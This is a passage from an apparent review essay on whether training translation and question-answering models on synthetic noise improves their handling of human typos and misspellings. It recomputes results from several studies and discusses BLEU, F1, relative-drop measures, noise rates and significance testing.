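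These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may well lose less, but more recent tests still find losses from typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on typos simulated from each language's keyboard layout. Both small and large models performed noticeably worse, and adding more examples to the prompt did not make them more robust.

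*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* found a clearer advantage for larger models, but it tested each model only on questions that model had answered correctly without typos. The advantage is hard to interpret because the models did not all get the same questions. GPT-4o, too, lost some accuracy on the Wikipedia edits that Wu and colleagues had selected because they misled other models.

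Two 2026 studies examine errors that random letter edits imitate poorly. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* covers non-native speakers' writing together with typing errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* covers mistakes made with the software that converts typed syllables into Japanese characters, where a slip can produce a correctly written but wrong word.

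### Whether noise training still adds anything

Noise training can recover little in a model that is already robust. If noise lowers a model's score by *L* points and training recovers a share *r* of that loss, the gain on noisy text is *rL*. If training recovered half the loss, as in the better translation results, OPUS would gain about 3.3 points on the English posts and GPT-3.5 about 0.6. In Issam and colleagues' experiment, clean training alone changed M2M100's score by more than 0.6 points. A gain of half a point could still be worth having in a service with millions of users, but detecting it would take a careful control.

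Peters and Martins tested correcting the source text before translation, not training on noise. When at least half of the words had errors, a large correction model raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points for some kinds of noise but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On Reddit posts, correction lowered the scores of all four models by at least one point. Noise training might do better because it does not overwrite the original words, but it has just as little room to improve models that already handle noise well.

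The two studies of noise training in newer models leave this open because neither shows whether the training helps a current language model with text that people write. Issam and colleagues included the right control but tested only synthetic grammatical errors, in translation systems that are small by current standards. Tao and colleagues experimented with larger language models, but they also used only synthetic noise and did not check whether the predictions were right.

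MultiLexNorm would allow a fairly simple test. One copy of a current model could train on clean sentences and another on noisy versions of the same sentences, and both could then translate MultiLexNorm's original posts and their cleaned versions. If the noise-trained copy lost less translation quality on the original posts and did no worse on the cleaned ones, synthetic noise would still be useful. The same two copies could also answer user-written questions, which would vary the task while keeping the model and the training noise the same.

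## How much of the disagreement comes from measurement?

The studies measure success differently. Belinkov and Bisk compare BLEU scores on misspelt text, Ravichander and colleagues report gains in F1 points, and Wu and colleagues define robustness as the percentage by which a model's score drops when the passage changes. These differences can make similar results look contradictory. They explain some of the contrast between translation and question answering, but the gap between the two translation studies appears on every measure.

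### One scale for three studies

The share of loss recovered compares three scores. *C*₀ is the clean-trained model's score on clean text, *N*₀ is the same model's score on noisy text, and *N*₁ is the noise-trained model's score on that noisy text:

$$R = \frac{N_1 - N_0}{C_0 - N_0}$$

In the 2019 study, the clean-trained model scored 34.20 on clean German and 12.49 on German with the most misspellings, a loss of 21.71 points. The noise-trained model scored 23.34 on the same misspelt text, which is 10.85 points more:

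$$R = \frac{23.34 - 12.49}{34.20 - 12.49} = \frac{10.85}{21.71} = 50\%$$

*R* is zero if noise training doesn't change performance on noisy text, and negative if it makes that performance worse. *R* reaches 100% when the noise-trained model does as well on noisy text as the old model did on clean text.

Karpukhin and colleagues print this ratio for their own experiments. The other percentages in the table are calculations from the scores in the papers.

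| Study | Training noise | Test with human noise | Points lost | Points regained | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk | Shuffles and keyboard typos | French misspellings | 25.1 | +1.3 | 5% |
| | | German misspellings | 20.8 | +1.6 | 8% |
| | | Czech misspellings | 15.8 | −1.5 | −9% |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | Four letter edits | French misspellings | 28.1 | +8.0 | 28% |
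| | | German misspellings | 21.7 | +10.9 | 50% |
| | | Czech misspellings | 10.8 | +2.3 | 21% |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Synthesised speech | Spoken questions | 17.5 | +8.8 | 50% |
| | Back-translation | Translated questions | 4.7 | +0.9 | 18% |
| | Synthesised speech | Retyped questions | 2.8 | +0.6 | 21% |
| | Keyboard typos | Retyped questions | 2.8 | +0.4 | 13% |

The 2019 translation results and the question-answering results cover about the same range, 13 to 50%. The 2018 results lie below all of them, even though the table uses the mixture that did best in French and German. Averaged over all five models that Belinkov and Bisk trained on synthetic noise alone, the share recovered is about zero in French, 2% in German and −7% in Czech.

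The two translation studies are most directly comparable on German. Both misspelt about 40% of the test words, and both models trained on clean text lost about 21 points. The noise-trained model regained 1.6 of those points in one study and 10.9 in the other, so the difference does not depend on converting the gains to percentages.

### BLEU, F1 and exact answers

A recovery of 50% in BLEU is not the same achievement as a recovery of 50% in F1. Suppose that each word of a translation matches the reference with probability *q*, independently of its neighbours. A run of *n* words then matches with probability *qⁿ*, and the geometric mean over runs of one to four words gives

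$$\text{BLEU} \approx 100 \times q^{(1+2+3+4)/4} = 100 \times q^{2.5}$$

If noise lowers *q*, the share of words the model gets right, from 0.9 to 0.5 and noise training raises it to 0.7, the model has regained half of the words it lost. But BLEU falls from 77 to 18 and recovers only to 41, which is 39% of the loss. A score that counts single words, as F1 roughly does, would show a 50% recovery. BLEU understates recovery from heavy damage, but not nearly enough to make a 50% recovery look like 5%.

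Two scores can disagree even on the same answers. Ravichander and colleagues also report how many of the 1,190 questions BERT answered exactly right:

| Test | Training noise | Exact answers lost | Exact answers regained | Share recovered, exact answers | Share recovered, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken questions | Synthesised speech | 236 | 136 | 58% | 50% |
| Translated questions | Back-translation | 47 | 1 | 2% | 18% |
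| Retyped questions | Synthesised speech | 43 | 19 | 44% | 21% |
| Retyped questions | Keyboard typos | 43 | 13 | 30% | 13% |

Changing the score barely affects the share for speech, but raises it from 13% to 30% for typing and reduces it almost to zero for translation. Both supporters and sceptics of the claim that synthetic typos prepare BERT for human ones could therefore cite the same experiment.

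The reason is that BERT lost so little to typing and translation errors in the first place. When the loss *L* = *C*₀ − *N*₀ is small, tiny changes in the scores produce large changes in the ratio. If a second training run would typically shift each of the three scores by *σ* points, independently of the others, the standard error of the share is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{1 + (1-R)^2 + R^2}$$

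If we guess that *σ* is half a point, this comes to 3 percentage points for the 2019 German misspellings and 24 for the retyped questions. The 13% in the first table is therefore compatible with both no benefit and a recovery of a third.

### How the noise rate changes the gain

The number of errors in the test strongly affects how useful noise training appears. Karpukhin and colleagues tested the same pair of models at three noise rates. The last column of the table below uses a different measure, the gap between a model's clean and noisy scores. It shows how much smaller this gap was, in percent, for the noise-trained model.

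| Language | Misspelt words | Points gained | Share recovered | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.4% | +0.22 | 15% | 61% |
| | 9.7% | +3.39 | 54% | 65% |
| | 39.4% | +10.85 | 50% | 53% |
| French | 3.3% | +1.15 | 51% | 36% |
| | 13.5% | +3.59 | 39% | 36% |
| | 53.7% | +7.95 | 28% | 27% |
| Czech | 1.6% | −0.12 | −14% | 32% |
| | 6.1% | +0.60 | 19% | 31% |
| | 24.5% | +2.27 | 21% | 25% |

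The gain in German grows fiftyfold from the lightest noise to the heaviest, although the reduction in the gap hardly changes. A simple model explains this. Suppose each percentage point of misspelt words costs the clean-trained model *a*₀ points and the noise-trained model *a*₁, and that noise training lowers the clean score by *c*. At a rate of *p* per cent, the gain and the share recovered are

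$$\text{gain} = (a_0 - a_1)\,p - c \qquad\qquad R = \left(1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}\right) - \frac{c}{a_0\,p}$$

The term in brackets is the reduction in the gap. The last term is the loss on clean text as a share of the loss from misspellings, so it grows as the noise gets lighter. With 2.4% of the German words misspelt, the gap shrinks by 61%, but the 0.67 points lost on clean text amount to 46% of the small loss from misspellings, which leaves a recovery of 15%. In French, the noise-trained model happened to score slightly higher on clean text, so light noise makes the recovery look larger instead of smaller.

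Training on noise lowered scores on clean text much more for Belinkov and Bisk's models than for the 2019 model. Their German model trained on shuffles and keyboard typos scored 2.8 points lower on clean text than the clean-trained one. They measured its gain on human errors at only one rate, with 40% of the words misspelt. If its losses also grew in proportion to the errors, it would match the clean-trained model at about 25% misspelt words, and the French model would do so at about 30%. With 10% of the German words misspelt, it would score 1.7 points below the clean-trained model, whereas the 2019 model gained 3.4 points at that rate. So the heavy test noise probably made the two studies' results look closer than they would in a realistic test.

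In question answering, the noise rate can change whether training on noise appears to help or hurt. On synthetic typos, which affected 24% of the words, BERT trained on all three kinds of noise scored 3.2 points higher than the model trained on clean text. On the retyped questions, where 7% of the words were wrong, it scored 3.3 points lower. The human typos were also of different kinds, but the noise-trained model starts 4 points behind on clean text and can hardly catch up when the typos lower scores so little.

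### When a smaller drop is not an improvement

Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the relative drop, *D* = (*C* − *N*)/*C*, where *C* and *N* are the same model's scores on the original and edited passages. *D* can shrink because the model does better on the edited passages or because it does worse on the original ones.

Both happened when they retrained DistilBERT on natural edits. On the first challenge set, its drop shrank from 32.43% to 18.24%, which sounds as though retraining had removed almost half of the problem. Its F1 on edited passages did rise, from 47.6 to 51.87, but its F1 on the original passages fell from 70.45 to 63.44. Had the original score stayed the same, the drop would have been

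$$\frac{70.45 - 51.87}{70.45} = 26.4\%$$

The better answers on edited passages thus account for about 6 of the 14 percentage points, and the worse answers on original passages for the other 8. The share of loss recovered is 19%. Even that leaves out the 7 points DistilBERT lost on the original passages. If a share *w* of the passages a system reads were as troublesome as these edited ones and the rest were like the originals, the change in its average score would be

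$$4.27\,w - 7.01\,(1 - w)$$

This is positive only if *w* exceeds 62%.

The relative drop can also shrink when a model gets worse on both the original and the edited passages. After the same retraining, BERT-large's score fell from 83.66 to 80.14 on the original passages and from 70.23 to 67.5 on the edited ones. Its relative drop went from 16.05% to 15.77%, which counts as a slight gain in robustness by this measure.

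If Belinkov and Bisk had used relative drop as their measure in the 2018 translation study, they could have reported instead that training on synthetic noise usually makes translation models more robust to human errors. Of the fifteen results for models trained only on synthetic noise, thirteen have a smaller relative drop on human errors than the clean-trained model, but only five have a higher score on them. The Czech model trained on shuffles and keyboard typos scored lower than the clean-trained model on both clean text (21.46 against 25.99) and misspelt text (8.72 against 10.20), yet its relative drop was smaller (59.4% against 60.8%).

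Wu and colleagues plot the changes in F1 alongside the drop, so their claim about synthetic noise doesn't depend on the ratio alone. However, the way they selected the questions is still a problem.

The 2019 result still holds when measured by relative drop. That drop shrank from 63% to 30% in German, from 71% to 51% in French and from 39% to 30% in Czech, with almost no loss on clean text.

### Repeated runs and extra data

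None of the four main studies reports repeated training runs or significance tests for its noise training. In the two translation studies, noise training used no more sentences than clean training, but in the two question-answering studies it also used extra data.

Some of the smaller studies did better in at least one respect. Zhuang and Zuccon tested whether their gain on real search queries was statistically significant, and Issam and colleagues trained a control model on clean versions of the same sentences.

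The 2018 study did not repeat its runs, so the spread of its results is the only guide to chance variation. The fifteen changes on human errors average −0.3 BLEU, with a standard deviation of 1.0. That spread also reflects real differences between the kinds of noise, and it comes from a different network than the 2019 results, but it gives a rough idea of which 2019 gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The large French and German gains are far outside it, but the Czech gain of 2.3 points is not much larger than the 2.1 points that one of the 2018 models lost.

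Chance also enters through the choice of test questions. McNemar's test, a standard check for two models that answer the same questions, looks only at the questions on which exactly one of them is right. If the noise-trained model alone is right on *b* questions and the clean-trained model alone on *c*, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be luck. Ravichander and colleagues do not give *b* and *c*, but their scores reveal the difference. For spoken questions it is 136. Even if the two models had disagreed on all 1,190 questions, *z* would be 3.9, so the gain is significant whatever the missing numbers are. For synthetic typos and retyped questions, the difference is 13, which would be significant only if the models disagreed on no more than 43 questions, or under 4% of the test. Two separately trained models could easily disagree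 on more than that. The test says nothing about how the results would vary with other speakers or typists, or with another training run.

Extra data is a more serious concern, because adding a noisy copy of every question roughly doubles the training set. Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT for two passes through the data. If they also made two passes through the larger set, the noise-trained models took about twice as many training steps. The obvious control would have been a model trained on clean data that saw every question twice as often.

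All three single-noise models had the same amount of extra data, so comparing them partly controls for its effect. On spoken questions, the model trained on speech noise led the other two by almost 8 points or more, which extra data alone cannot explain. On translated questions, the back-translation model led the other two by only 0.5 and 0.6 points, less than its 0.85-point gain over the clean-trained model. On retyped questions, the three models were up to 1.4 points apart, more than three times the gain from training on typos.

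### What a comparable study would report

The most useful and easiest step would be to report scores on both clean and noisy text, before and after noise training. Every measure discussed here can be calculated from those four scores, and readers can use them to decide how much accuracy on clean text they would give up. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that Vaibhav and colleagues, in their Reddit experiments, did not report how training on their noise affected scores on clean text.

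Studies should be equally open about the noise rate. Ravichander and colleagues describe the rate of synthetic errors as a design decision that depends on whether the aim is a realistic test or a stress test. A study that reports results at several rates, including one close to that of real writing, serves both aims and shows the rate at which noise training begins to help.

They also advise researchers to collect natural noise whenever they can, and otherwise to simulate the errors likely in their own application. In their experiments, synthetic test sets ranked four models in the same order as natural ones, so they suggest that synthetic sets can help researchers choose a model. Accuracy on clean questions was a poor substitute. BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on clean questions, at 84.66 and 84.42, but on spoken questions BERT scored 67.13 and RoBERTa 73.61.

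Which training method scores higher depends on whether the test typos are synthetic or human. On synthetic typos, training on typos beat training on speech noise by 2.2 points, but on human typos, training on speech noise did slightly better. A test made with the same program as the training data mostly measures how well the model has learned the kinds of errors that program produces.

Large language models may also have seen the test passages during training, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. If a model has memorized the original passage but not the edited one, the gap between the two scores partly measures memorization.

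Training several models with noise and several without, on equal amounts of data, would show how much of a gain is due to chance. Researchers who can't afford this can still publish every model's output for every test item. Anyone could then count how often two models disagree, rescore the answers with another measure, and separate the errors in the test text that the synthetic noise program can produce from those it cannot.
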